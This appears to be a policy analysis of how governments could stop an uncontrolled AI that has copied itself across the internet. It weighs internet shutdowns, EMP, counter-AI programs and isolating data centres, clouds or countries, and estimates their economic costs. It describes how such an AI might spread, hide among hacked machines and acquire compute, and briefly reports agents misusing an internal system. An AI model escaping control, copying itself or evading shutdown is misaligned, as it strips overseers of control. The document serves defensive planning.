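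Restoring the connections would also be dangerous. Iran's restoration on 26 May was abrupt and centrally coordinated. The next day, the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reported that connectivity had reached about 86 per cent of its earlier level, although traffic was only at about 40 per cent. After a restoration like this, an AI's surviving copies could find each other again within minutes. Reconnecting one region or industry at a time, and watching each for signs of the AI, would be safer but would prolong the disruption for everyone still waiting.

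### Electromagnetic pulse and AI against AI

Vermeer assesses two other extreme options. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy, and the walls of a data centre would protect much of what was inside. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The pulse might also do more harm to people's ability to resist than to the AI. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

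The other option is to use AI programs against the uncontrolled AI. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the uncontrolled AI needed. Another would hunt down and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work than his other options, but stresses that they are highly speculative. A hunting program could run on whole data centres, while the uncontrolled AI might have to steal its computing power a little at a time. But the restrictions needed to keep the hunting program under control might make it too weak to succeed, and without them it could become a second uncontrolled AI.

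These tools are also hard to combine with an internet shutdown, because a program that spreads online needs the same connections as the AI it targets. Vermeer suggests releasing the tools first and cutting the connections afterwards. But officials would then have to leave the AI connected for longer, hoping that an untested program could remove it.

### Isolating a data centre

Vermeer left local measures out of his analysis because they lack worldwide reach, but he thinks they are likely to be critical parts of any overall strategy. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, think shutting down an AI confined to data centres would be technically fairly straightforward, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers. They judge that controls at data centres face no technological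 hurdles, but that tools for monitoring or restricting consumer computers do not yet exist even as working prototypes.

Disconnecting one data centre could help most when an AI is running at a known site and has not yet copied itself elsewhere. Unlike cutting the power, this leaves the machines running, so investigators can study what is in their memory. Officials can also reconnect the site within minutes if the alarm proves false. The operator would have to cut every connection at nearly the same time, since a single data-centre link could transmit the one-terabyte model in 13 minutes. A forgotten backup line or mobile modem could still carry messages, but would probably be too slow to transmit a large model.

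Officials would first have to find where the AI is running. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing it through the network addresses it uses, but they warn that finding it could be effectively impossible if it is hiding among many hacked machines. Isolating the wrong building would cut off that building's customers and might alert the AI.

### Isolating a cloud provider

An AI might instead rent servers in several countries from one cloud company. The company could suspend the accounts involved and block the affected machines from sending data. Its other customers would stay online, and nobody would need to disconnect those countries. The company could also act across borders much faster than governments could.

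This would help in the middle case described earlier, in which a model too large for ordinary devices has spread across a few providers' data centres. The providers would have to act together, or the AI could move from one to the next. They would also need to recognise its accounts. Barnett and colleagues recommend strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and websites for hiring freelance workers, to make it harder for an AI to obtain computing power, money and human help.

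If a cloud provider could not tell which accounts belonged to the AI, it might have to disconnect a whole region or its entire network. Facebook's accident shows that a huge company can go offline within minutes. But thousands of organisations use a major cloud provider's machines, so disconnecting them would be much closer to a partial internet shutdown than to closing an account. It would make sense only if the provider hosted most of the AI's copies or had lost control of its own management systems.

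### Isolating a country

Cutting a country's external links could help if all the copies of the AI were in that country and it needed time to remove them. The disconnection would protect everyone else. A country that was still free of the AI might also disconnect to keep it out. This would protect only that country, but it would not have to wait for anyone else to agree.

How easily a country could cut itself off depends heavily on its geography. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 broke Tonga's only international cable, and the island nation depended on limited satellite links for about five weeks. A country like that could isolate itself by switching off very little equipment. Vermeer thinks the US government might be able to disconnect the United States if it could coerce all of the country's Tier 1 providers at once. But American companies have many private cables and foreign data centres,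 so a US shutdown would probably leave far more gaps than Iran's did.

Even a leak of 1 per cent can be too much, depending on the country's usual capacity. If a country normally exchanges 10 terabits a second with the rest of the world, a 1 per cent leak would carry 100 gigabits a second, enough to send the one-terabyte model in 80 seconds if the AI could use all of it. In practice the AI would have to share the remaining capacity, and officials could limit how much each permitted user sent. Capping the size of transfers might therefore do more to stop copying than further reducing the number of people online.

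Other countries could also try to isolate a country whose government refused to remove an AI. They would have to block its traffic at every border, including traffic routed through neutral neighbours, and satellite links would be harder to block than cables. Isolation could slow the AI's spread while diplomats negotiated, but it would also cut the country's technicians off from foreign help and might persuade its government that the emergency was a pretext for an attack.

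None of these measures would do much against a capable AI that was small enough to run on ordinary devices and had already reached millions of them in most countries. For incidents in which people could not regain control, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, to restrict what an AI could attack. Water systems that staff can run by hand and hospitals that keep records offline would give an AI fewer targets, and would also let a government disconnect its networks for longer in cases where a shutdown might still work.

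## The economic damage a shutdown would do

The players in RAND's exercises wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy, but they had no estimates. Past internet shutdowns and accidents at technology companies provide rough figures, though not for some of the measures that officials would most need to know about.

### From one model to the power grid

The table lists the main measures, roughly from least to most disruptive. The figures come from different methods and economies, so they show scale rather than an exact ranking.

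| Measure | Closest real case | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling one model | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No reliable total |
| Disabling all leading AI services | None | None |
| Shutting a cloud region | Amazon's northern Virginia region, October 2025 | $500–650 million for US companies, over about 10 hours |
| Cutting a country's internet | Iran, 2026 | $10–80 million a day |
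| Cutting the global internet | None | None measured. Very roughly $50 billion a day if an American estimate holds worldwide |
| Cutting electricity | North-eastern United States and Ontario, August 2003 | $4–10 billion in the United States, where some areas had no power for up to four days |

Iran's shutdown looks cheaper than Amazon's accident mainly because Iran's economy is small. It produces roughly $1 billion of goods and services a day at market exchange rates, while the United States produces more than $80 billion.

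Losing one model does limited harm when customers have another to use. After the June order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), Anthropic sent new sessions to each user's default model or to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error (AM.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*). Some customers said they could not switch so easily. Legion, a start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government, claiming that losing Fable had done it irreparable harm and threatened its existence (24 Канал, *На уряд США подали до суду через заборону Claude Fable 5*). Fable had been public for only three days, so either Legion had come to depend on it very quickly or its lawyers exaggerated the harm.

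During the June outage, Anthropic's customers could use its older models or a competitor's, so the outage is a poor guide to what would happen if a government disabled every leading AI service. Shutting down even one large provider could strain the others. If a provider handling a third of all AI work went offline, its competitors would need 50 per cent more computing capacity to take over that work.

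A power cut stops most of what an internet shutdown stops, as well as refrigeration, heating and water pumps. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, modelled a cyberattack that left 93 million Americans without electricity, and estimated the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. The attackers in that scenario damage generators. A government cutting the power would try to avoid such damage, so its cut might be easier to reverse.

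### Three ways to estimate the cost of an internet shutdown

The best-known formula comes from Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, studied 81 shutdowns in 19 countries. For a national shutdown, his method amounts to:

cost = yearly GDP × (days ÷ 365) × digital share of the economy × 2.54

The last number comes from an earlier finding that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. West assumes the same ratio holds for money, so every dollar lost online costs the rest of the economy another $1.54. For a regional shutdown, he also multiplies by the share of the population affected, and for a mobile shutdown, by the share of people with mobile subscriptions. If a government blocks only free apps, he replaces the digital share with 0.23 per cent of GDP. These variations give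 him six formulas.

West's American example assumes a GDP of $18.4 trillion and a digital share of 6 per cent, which puts the cost of a week offline at about $54 billion. Boing Boing (2016) quotes his figure for a full year, $2.8 trillion, which is just the weekly figure multiplied by 52. That is about 15 per cent of American output, which seems implausibly low for a year without the internet.

West calls his estimates conservative because they leave out lost tax revenue, workers' lower productivity, and the loss of confidence among investors and customers. But he also does not subtract purchases that people only postpone, and these could be most of the total for a shutdown of a few hours.

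NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* is an online calculator that combines West's method with one designed for African countries. NetBlocks, which monitors internet disruptions, describes the results as rough estimates and lists its latest data update as November 2021. For the largest economies, the tool takes West's figures for the digital share of the economy and raises them by 10 per cent for each year since he published them. If that increase compounds, West's 5.4 per cent for the United States becomes 8.7 per cent after five years and 14 per cent after ten, without any new measurement. When NetBlocks launched the tool, an Internet Society official said that it could not quantify a shutdown's harm to people.

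The Internet Society's own calculator, NetLoss, uses statistics instead of an assumed digital share. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, describe the research behind it, which covers 92 countries from 2019 to 2022. They first predict when shutdowns occur, using elections, unrest, earlier shutdowns and the government's technical ability to order one. They then test whether the predicted shutdowns go with lower output. This is meant to separate the effect of a shutdown from that of the crisis that prompted it. The calculator turns the result into a formula:

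cost = estimated effect of one day × daily GDP × days × share of that year's shutdowns that were of this type

Internet Society (2025) guidance gives a worked example in which a ten-day internet shutdown in India costs $83 million, or $8.3 million a day. It multiplies daily output of about $27.9 billion, adjusted for local prices, by an effect of 0.085 per cent, and then by 35 per cent, the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional. The last factor is hard to justify, because the formula would give a lower cost for the same national blackout if governments had blocked more individual apps that year.

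The methods disagree enormously about what one day offline would cost India:

| Source of the estimate | Cost of one day |
|---|---|
| NetLoss guidance, 2025 | $8.3 million |
| NetLoss paper, main text | $68 million |
| COST, as quoted in the NetLoss paper | $1.4 billion |
| NetLoss paper, appendix | $8 billion |

The two figures in the paper seem to differ mostly because the main text gives the effect of an extra day of shutdown as 0.003 percentage points of GDP, while the appendix multiplies GDP by 0.003, which is a hundred times more. The paper also puts the cost of each extra day at $86.58 per person, which is more than the average daily output in its sample, about $59 per person. Tagat and colleagues warn that their results are correlations and do not prove that shutdowns caused the losses. When they accounted for COVID-19, the link between shutdowns and GDP was no longer statistically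 significant.

All three methods draw mainly on shutdowns in poorer countries, and those shutdowns were usually partial or short. An official in Washington or London could use the methods to guess the order of magnitude of the economic damage from a brief outage, but not to predict the damage from a month offline.

### What Iran's shutdowns cost

Iran provides the best recent test, because its second shutdown of 2026 lasted 87 days. Even there, people who knew the economy well gave very different figures:

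- $10–15 million a day, from an official of an Iranian technology trade body, quoted in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*.
- About $34.5 million a day for the economy as a whole, from the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, in January. CE Report's *Iran’s economy faces massive losses amid prolonged internet shutdown* puts his estimate for the core digital economy at only $3.5 million.
- More than $37 million a day, from NetBlocks, cited in the University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*.
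- $70–80 million a day, from Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce.

Some news reports overstate Kolahi's estimate. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) says that indirect losses were probably twice the direct losses of $30–40 million, but the longer quotation in ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) shows that he thought the two were equal and put the total at $70–80 million. ASL19 also found that the ministry had not explained its calculation, so the estimate may be close to the NetBlocks figure only because both used similar assumptions.

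Over 87 days, these estimates imply a total of $0.9 billion to $7 billion, or roughly 1 to 8 per cent of Iran's output during the shutdown. A complete cut would have cost more. SBS reports that a slow domestic network still provided a few basic services, and the government gave selected businesses full access. War, inflation and an American blockade of Iranian ports were damaging the economy at the same time, so nobody can measure precisely how much the shutdown added.

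The losses also fell unevenly. Kolahi said that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin, and that only about 3 per cent of the two to three million workers in the digital economy had insurance, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*. Even a loss of 3 per cent of national output can ruin a few hundred thousand households.

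### Two accidents in richer economies

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at that amount. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has some interest in drawing attention to their cost.

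The losses by industry are more informative than the total. Six airlines lost about $860 million, or 1.7 days of revenue, while manufacturers lost $36 million, or less than six minutes of revenue. An airline cannot sell empty seats after the flight has left, but a factory can often keep its machines running and catch up on paperwork later. Health care and banking together accounted for 57 per cent of the losses but only 20 per cent of the companies' revenue.

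Amazon's outage on 20 October 2025 is closer to what would happen if a government shut down a cloud region. A fault in Amazon's internal domain name system disabled many of the services at its northern Virginia site. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates American companies' losses at $500–650 million. Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted about 70,000 organisations worldwide. CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated losses of $38–581 million, counting only what insurers would pay.

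The first phase lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes, mostly while Americans were asleep. Many customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for another seven and a half hours, so they could not add capacity as the working day began. A government that disconnected a region for two hours could disrupt it for much longer. The disruption could also spread, because some of Amazon's services elsewhere rely on northern Virginia to check users' identities and manage their machines.

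At the same hourly rate, a full day would have cost American companies $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion. A daytime outage would probably have cost more, since much of this one happened overnight.

### A worked example for the United States

A simple calculation gives a sense of what larger shutdowns might cost. American output is a little over $30 trillion a year. At $30 trillion, that is about $82 billion a day, and

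loss = $82 billion × share of activity halted × days

| Share of activity halted | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.6 billion | $12 billion | $49 billion |
| 5% | $4.1 billion | $29 billion | $123 billion |
| 15% | $12 billion | $86 billion | $370 billion |
| 40% | $33 billion | $230 billion | $990 billion |

The 2 per cent row is slightly above the daily rate of loss in the Amazon accident, if companies' losses are a fair proxy for lost output. Estimates for Iran range from 1 to 8 per cent. West's method gives about 15 per cent for a national internet shutdown. The 40 per cent row is an assumed figure for a shutdown so complete that many people cannot pay, travel or receive deliveries.

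World output is about $120 trillion a year, or $330 billion a day. If a global internet shutdown halted the same 15 per cent of activity, it would cost about $50 billion a day. If losses were instead proportional to Iran's, it would cost between $3 billion and $26 billion a day. But Iran's trading partners stayed online during its shutdown, so a global shutdown would probably be worse for each country than a national one.

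Lost output also leaves out much of what people care about. A patient's death hardly changes GDP, and repairing a ruined water system eventually adds to it.

### Why the damage may grow faster than time

The formula assumes that the thirtieth day of a shutdown costs the same as the first. In the first hours the true cost may be lower, because people postpone purchases and shops sell what is already on the shelves. Later it could rise sharply as stocks run out and one failure causes another.

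Payments would probably fail first. When the Rogers network failed in July 2022, Interac debit payments stopped working across Canada, including for customers of other phone companies. People could use cash for a day or two, but cash machines need network connections and banks need access to account balances. After a week or two, employers might be unable to pay wages.

**Food** depends on frequent deliveries. In June 2025 United Natural Foods, a large American distributor, took its systems offline after a cyberattack, and some supermarkets had empty shelves within days. Only one distributor was affected, and its customers could still phone or email another supplier.

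A computer outage can keep patients from getting medicine even when warehouses are full. In February 2024 hackers disabled Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Pharmacies struggled to check patients' insurance, and such delays can be dangerous for people who need drugs like insulin. Many hospitals went weeks without normal payments.

**Water** is less vulnerable to an internet shutdown, because staff can run many treatment plants locally. But the plants need chemicals, and most need electricity. During the Texas power crisis of February 2021, burst pipes and power cuts at treatment plants disrupted water supplies for more than 14 million people.

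Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages or a complete breakdown of supply chains. He has no historical example on this scale, and these smaller cases show only that individual links in a supply chain can break. But they suggest that the failures would reinforce one another, because a water plant that cannot pay its supplier may not receive its chemicals.

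Suppose a shutdown costs the United States $12.3 billion on the first day, or 15 per cent of daily output. If the daily cost stays the same, the total after 30 days is $370 billion. If people adapt and the daily cost falls by 2 per cent a day, the total is about $280 billion. If shortages make it rise by 5 per cent a day, the total is about $820 billion, and the country loses over 60 per cent of its output on the last day. Nobody knows which path a real shutdown would follow. Iran's government avoided the worst of these paths partly by reconnecting essential services.

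Failure to eradicate the AI would add to the cost. Suppose officials end the shutdown after 10 days, at a cost of $123 billion, with a 40 per cent chance that a working copy survives and they have to start again. If every attempt carries the same risk, the expected total is $123 billion ÷ 0.6, or $205 billion. If extending each shutdown by four days reduced the risk to 10 per cent, each attempt would cost $173 billion, but the expected total would fall to about $192 billion. These estimates leave out the harm the AI would do between shutdowns. They also optimistically assume that shops and hospitals could restock before a second shutdown.

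### How dependence on AI raises the cost

The more people use AI, the more a shutdown aimed at it would cost. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter said they were using AI agents at least moderately, and many were moving AI from trials to company-wide use. Only one in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A company that doesn't keep track of what its agents do will probably struggle to replace them at short notice. The survey excludes companies that don't use AI, so the shares for all businesses would be lower.

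A company that loses AI can lose much more output than it gained by adopting it. For example, an insurer might once have had ten clerks who processed 1,000 claims a day, and now have two who process 1,200 with AI. AI has raised its output by 200 claims a day. Without AI, the two clerks can process only 200, so the insurer processes 1,000 fewer claims a day until it can hire and train more clerks.

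The same logic applies to a whole economy. The daily loss depends on how much work involves AI and on how much of that work people can no longer do without it. The figures below are invented to show how the two combine:

| | Work involving AI | Part of it that stops without AI | Daily loss in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light dependence | 5% | 30% | $1.2 billion |
| Heavy dependence | 30% | 70% | $17 billion |

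In this example, AI use rises sixfold but the cost of losing it rises fourteenfold, because people also lose the ability to do the work themselves. This gives governments a reason to practise shutdowns early, while mistakes are still relatively cheap. It also supports the pessimists' fear that acting gets harder each year a government waits. Spare models and trained staff would slow the rise in cost, as Sienicki and Sienicki suggest, but only if companies paid for them.

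### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Gruetzemacher does not estimate these costs in dollars. He sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure officials would have to restrict:

- *Class 0* needs only targeted measures, up to the isolation of a single data centre.
- *Class 1* justifies serious restrictions on computing, networks or robots, such as closing a cloud region or disconnecting part of the internet.
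- *Class 2* justifies emergency shutdowns of essential infrastructure such as electricity and factories. He expects this to disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and would reserve it for the imminent loss of humanity's power over its own future.

His rule for choosing among them is that the threat should be at least about as damaging as the response. A government that expected an AI to do $10 billion of damage could justify closing a cloud region for a day, but not cutting off the whole country's internet for a week at a cost of $86 billion.

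The rule is sensible, but Class 1 is too broad to guide a decision. It covers both shutting down a cloud region, which would cost about $1.5 billion a day, and shutting down the global internet, which might cost $50 billion a day. Gruetzemacher accepts that the boundaries are unclear. Officials would need several levels within Class 1, each with its own damage estimate and its own person authorised to approve a shutdown.

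He distinguishes circuit-breakers, the automatic cut-offs he recommends for accidental incidents, from deliberate escalation against an AI that resists. He thinks governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, at the level of a facility, a country or the world, because power grids and nuclear reactors already use similar devices. Preparing to escalate would require much harder decisions about national security powers.

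A circuit-breaker is cheap only if the system restarts quickly. If losses ran at the average rate of the Amazon accident, a one-hour halt would cost American companies $50–65 million. If customers needed most of a day to recover, the cost could be ten times higher. Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised circuit-breaker to disconnect the system by default. This is safer if an AI tampers with the controls, but it would let a human saboteur cause a shutdown by damaging the circuit-breaker. He generally advises against circuit-breakers for Class 2 because a false alarm would do too much harm.

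### Whether resilience would make leaders readier to act

Gruetzemacher argues that governments should prepare society to survive emergency measures such as a shutdown, because leaders will be more willing to order one if they know that people will still have food, medicine and water. He adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from trying to take control. He also considers these preparations politically easier than slowing AI development.

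The first step of this argument follows from his rule. Suppose leaders believe an AI would do $200 billion of damage and that a week's shutdown costing $86 billion would prevent all of it. They should act if they are at least 43 per cent sure the threat is real. If preparation halves the cost, they need to be only about 22 per cent sure, and could act sooner. But nearly four in five shutdowns ordered at exactly that level of confidence would be false alarms. Each would do less harm, but critics of shutdown powers would still have reason to object.

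Iran offers some support, since its domestic network helped the government sustain the longer shutdown. The evidence is imperfect, because that shutdown happened during a war and the government was trying to control its population. It also illustrates how a government that can keep hospitals and banks online can silence its critics for longer, a danger Gruetzemacher does not discuss.

People also hesitate for reasons other than economic damage. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing an internal system and let the test continue, though stopping it would have cost the wider economy almost nothing. Resilience would not have helped them recognise the danger. RAND's players, by contrast, favoured aggressive measures even though they had no idea what these would cost. They were playing a game, so this is weak evidence that a real president would care as little about cost.

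Gruetzemacher's claim that resilience is politically easy is less convincing. He reports that no state has acted on research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and he doubts that existing government plans would work in a nationwide crisis. Stockpiles cost money every year, and voters may never see the benefit. Jackson offers a more practical reason to pay for them. He expects accidents involving AI to become common because AI is being built into complex, tightly connected systems that leave little time to correct errors. Companies and countries that recover quickly would therefore keep more of AI's benefits, and a slower adopter could eventually overtake a careless leader.

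Governments would also have to choose what to protect. Backup generators keep hospital patients alive during a power cut, but at a data centre they can keep an uncontrolled AI running. Payment cards that work offline and stocks of medicine would reduce the harm to people without giving the AI more computers or connections. They would be just as useful in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government could justify buying them even if it thought an AI was unlikely to escape.

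## How much damage societies would accept

A government that knew how much damage a shutdown would do would still have to decide whether that damage was acceptable. "Acceptable" could mean that the harm avoided would justify the damage, that people say they would tolerate it, or that governments have imposed similar damage before. These standards can lead to very different conclusions. Voters can reject a policy whose calculated benefits outweigh the damage, and governments have sometimes adopted very damaging policies without anyone having calculated the damage.

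### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose officials suspect that an AI is out of control. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the damage it would do if nobody acted, *e* the chance that a shutdown would prevent that damage, and *C* the cost of the shutdown.

- If the government does nothing, it should expect to lose *p* × *L*.
- If it orders a shutdown, it pays *C* for certain. It also loses *L* if the threat is real and the shutdown fails, so its expected loss is *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*.

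The shutdown has the lower expected loss when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Suppose an AI would do $10 billion of damage, and closing a cloud region for a day would cost $1.5 billion. If the shutdown is 90 per cent likely to work, officials should act once they are about 17 per cent sure the threat is real. If it is only 30 per cent likely to work, they should be 50 per cent sure. If it is only 10 per cent likely to work, they should not close the region, because the expected benefit is only $1 billion even when the threat is certain.

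Applying the rule to a catastrophe requires a way to compare deaths with money. Governments use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate this value from surveys and from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. It isn't the price of a particular person's life or a limit on what a rescue team should spend to save someone.

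At $10 million each, a million deaths would count as a loss of $10 trillion. The table shows how sure officials would have to be before acting against a threat of that size or the $10 billion threat. It uses the earlier estimate of $86 billion for a week without the internet in the United States.

| Measure | Damage if nobody acts | 90% likely to work | 30% likely to work | 10% likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
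| Closing a cloud region for a day | $10 billion | 17% | 50% | Never worth it |
| Closing a cloud region for a day | $10 trillion | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Cutting the national internet for a week | $10 billion | Never worth it | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| Cutting the national internet for a week | $10 trillion | 1% | 3% | 9% |

A catastrophic threat can therefore justify drastic action on weak evidence, but only if the action has a reasonable chance of working. If a week without the internet had a 1 per cent chance of stopping the AI, officials would have to be 86 per cent sure that the $10 trillion threat was real to justify it. So Vermeer's doubts about internet shutdowns matter as much as any estimate of the damage.

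The most dangerous AI is also likely to be the hardest to stop, so combining the worst damage with the best chance of success overstates the value of a shutdown. Suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance of a weak AI that would do $50 billion of damage, and a 1 per cent chance of a very capable AI that would do $10 trillion. A shutdown would stop the weak AI 80 per cent of the time and the capable one 5 per cent of the time. It is therefore worth $4 billion against the weak AI and $5 billion against the capable one, or $9 billion in all. Multiplying the total probability by the average damage and the average chance of success would give $77 billion, more than eight times the correct figure.

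Officials should also compare each measure with the next cheaper one. If closing a cloud region has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the $10 trillion threat and cutting the national internet has a 60 per cent chance, cutting the internet adds only ten percentage points for an extra $84.5 billion. That extra spending is worthwhile only if the threat is at least 8.5 per cent likely, although comparing the internet cut with doing nothing would put the threshold at 1.4 per cent.

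### How much Jones would spend

The best-known attempt to put a price on preventing an AI catastrophe is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones starts with COVID-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response, mostly by limiting their activities. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones argues that a similar expense could be reasonable.

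American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, this comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less to remove only part of it.

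Jones then builds a model to allow for this. In its main version, there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model counts only people alive today. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent.

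| Change to the main version | Recommended spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn values. Average recommended spending was 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

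These percentages look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. In slides from August 2025, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 a person, less than a third of the $85,000 it would cost. The model in the March draft seems to include ten years of spending in the calculation of how far the risk falls, but only one year's in the calculation of what people give up. With that corrected, the main version would not justify any spending if only the lives of people alive today counted. It would if the risk were 5 per cent, because spending a year's GDP would then bring a risk reduction worth $125,000 a person.

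The published chapter still says that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. Stanford's business school reported in January that Jones does not claim to know the exact figure (Gilson, 2026). His broader point still holds: people value staying alive so highly that even a small risk of death justifies large spending, provided the spending works.

Growiec and Prettner reach an even larger figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They estimate how much an imaginary ruler who cared equally about everyone's welfare would give up to avoid an AI catastrophe. Even at the very low risk estimates associated with Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI doom, the ruler would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever. But this assumes that the spending would remove the danger completely. Nobody can guarantee that, so the figure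 is closer to an upper limit on what would be worth spending.

### Objections to pricing a catastrophe

**The probabilities are partly guesswork.** Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these estimates against. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that its forecasters disagreed about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity, partly because some expected that earlier warning events would lead governments to impose protective rules.

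In an emergency, officials would instead need to estimate the chance that this particular alarm is real, and their estimate would depend heavily on how likely they thought an escape was beforehand. Suppose two groups of officials use the same decision rule and receive the same evidence, which is 20 times as likely if an AI has escaped as if it has not. If the first group initially put the chance that an escape was under way at one in 1,000, it should now put it at about 2 per cent, and if the second started at one in 100, it should now be at about 17 per cent. In the table above, the first group would cut the internet for a week only if this was very likely to work, while the second would do so even with a 10 per cent chance of success.

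*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the related objection that such estimates assume an AI with the wrong goals would harm people. It argues that economists should also ask what incentives the AI would have to help or harm people. This is a fair criticism of estimates about AI in general, but it applies less once a particular AI is breaking into hospitals, because officials then have evidence of what it does.

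**Most of these calculations ignore future generations.** Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and Jones's recommendation nearly doubles when he counts just one more generation. But if governments gave full weight to all future people, almost any sacrifice today could be justified. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument that demands so much of the present generation, and they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments now do. So it is reasonable to leave distant generations out of an emergency rule, at least where the threat to living people is large enough to justify action.

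**A shutdown would concentrate its cost in days or weeks**, when people cannot easily adjust, whereas the spending Jones considers would pay for years of work on making AI safer. Losing 40 per cent of output for a month costs about as much as losing 3.3 per cent for a year, but only the first is likely to leave people without medicine. Officials can partly allow for this by counting the deaths a shutdown would cause as well as those it would prevent. At the usual value of $10 million per life, 1,000 deaths from a shutdown would add $10 billion to its cost.

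The two also differ in what people give up by being careful. Spending on safety every year, or developing AI more slowly, means giving up some of the wealth that AI might create. In earlier work, Jones found that people with one common attitude to wealth would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction in exchange for much faster growth. Leaving an uncontrolled AI running would not bring such growth in return for the risk, so the case for shutting it down depends less on how much people value growth.

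### What people say they would pay

No published survey seems to have asked what people would pay, or how long they would go without the internet, to stop a dangerous AI. Many polls show support for caution, but they say little about its price:

- According to Gallup, 9 per cent of American adults want the government to put the speed of AI development ahead of safety and data-security rules. Another 11 per cent are unsure, and the remaining 80 per cent would keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly.
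- Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of Americans favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks.
- Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* puts support for an immediate pause at 64 per cent. The institute campaigns for such limits.
- In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 per cent to 21 per cent, but preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17 per cent.

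The last of these is the most informative because voters had to choose. It suggests that many people who want an off switch would rather keep using AI under rules than lose it. Gallup's question also involved a trade-off, but slower progress is a vague loss that most people would not notice in their finances.

A conjoint experiment is a better way to measure trade-offs. Researchers show people pairs of proposals with randomly varied features and record which one each person chooses. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did this with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

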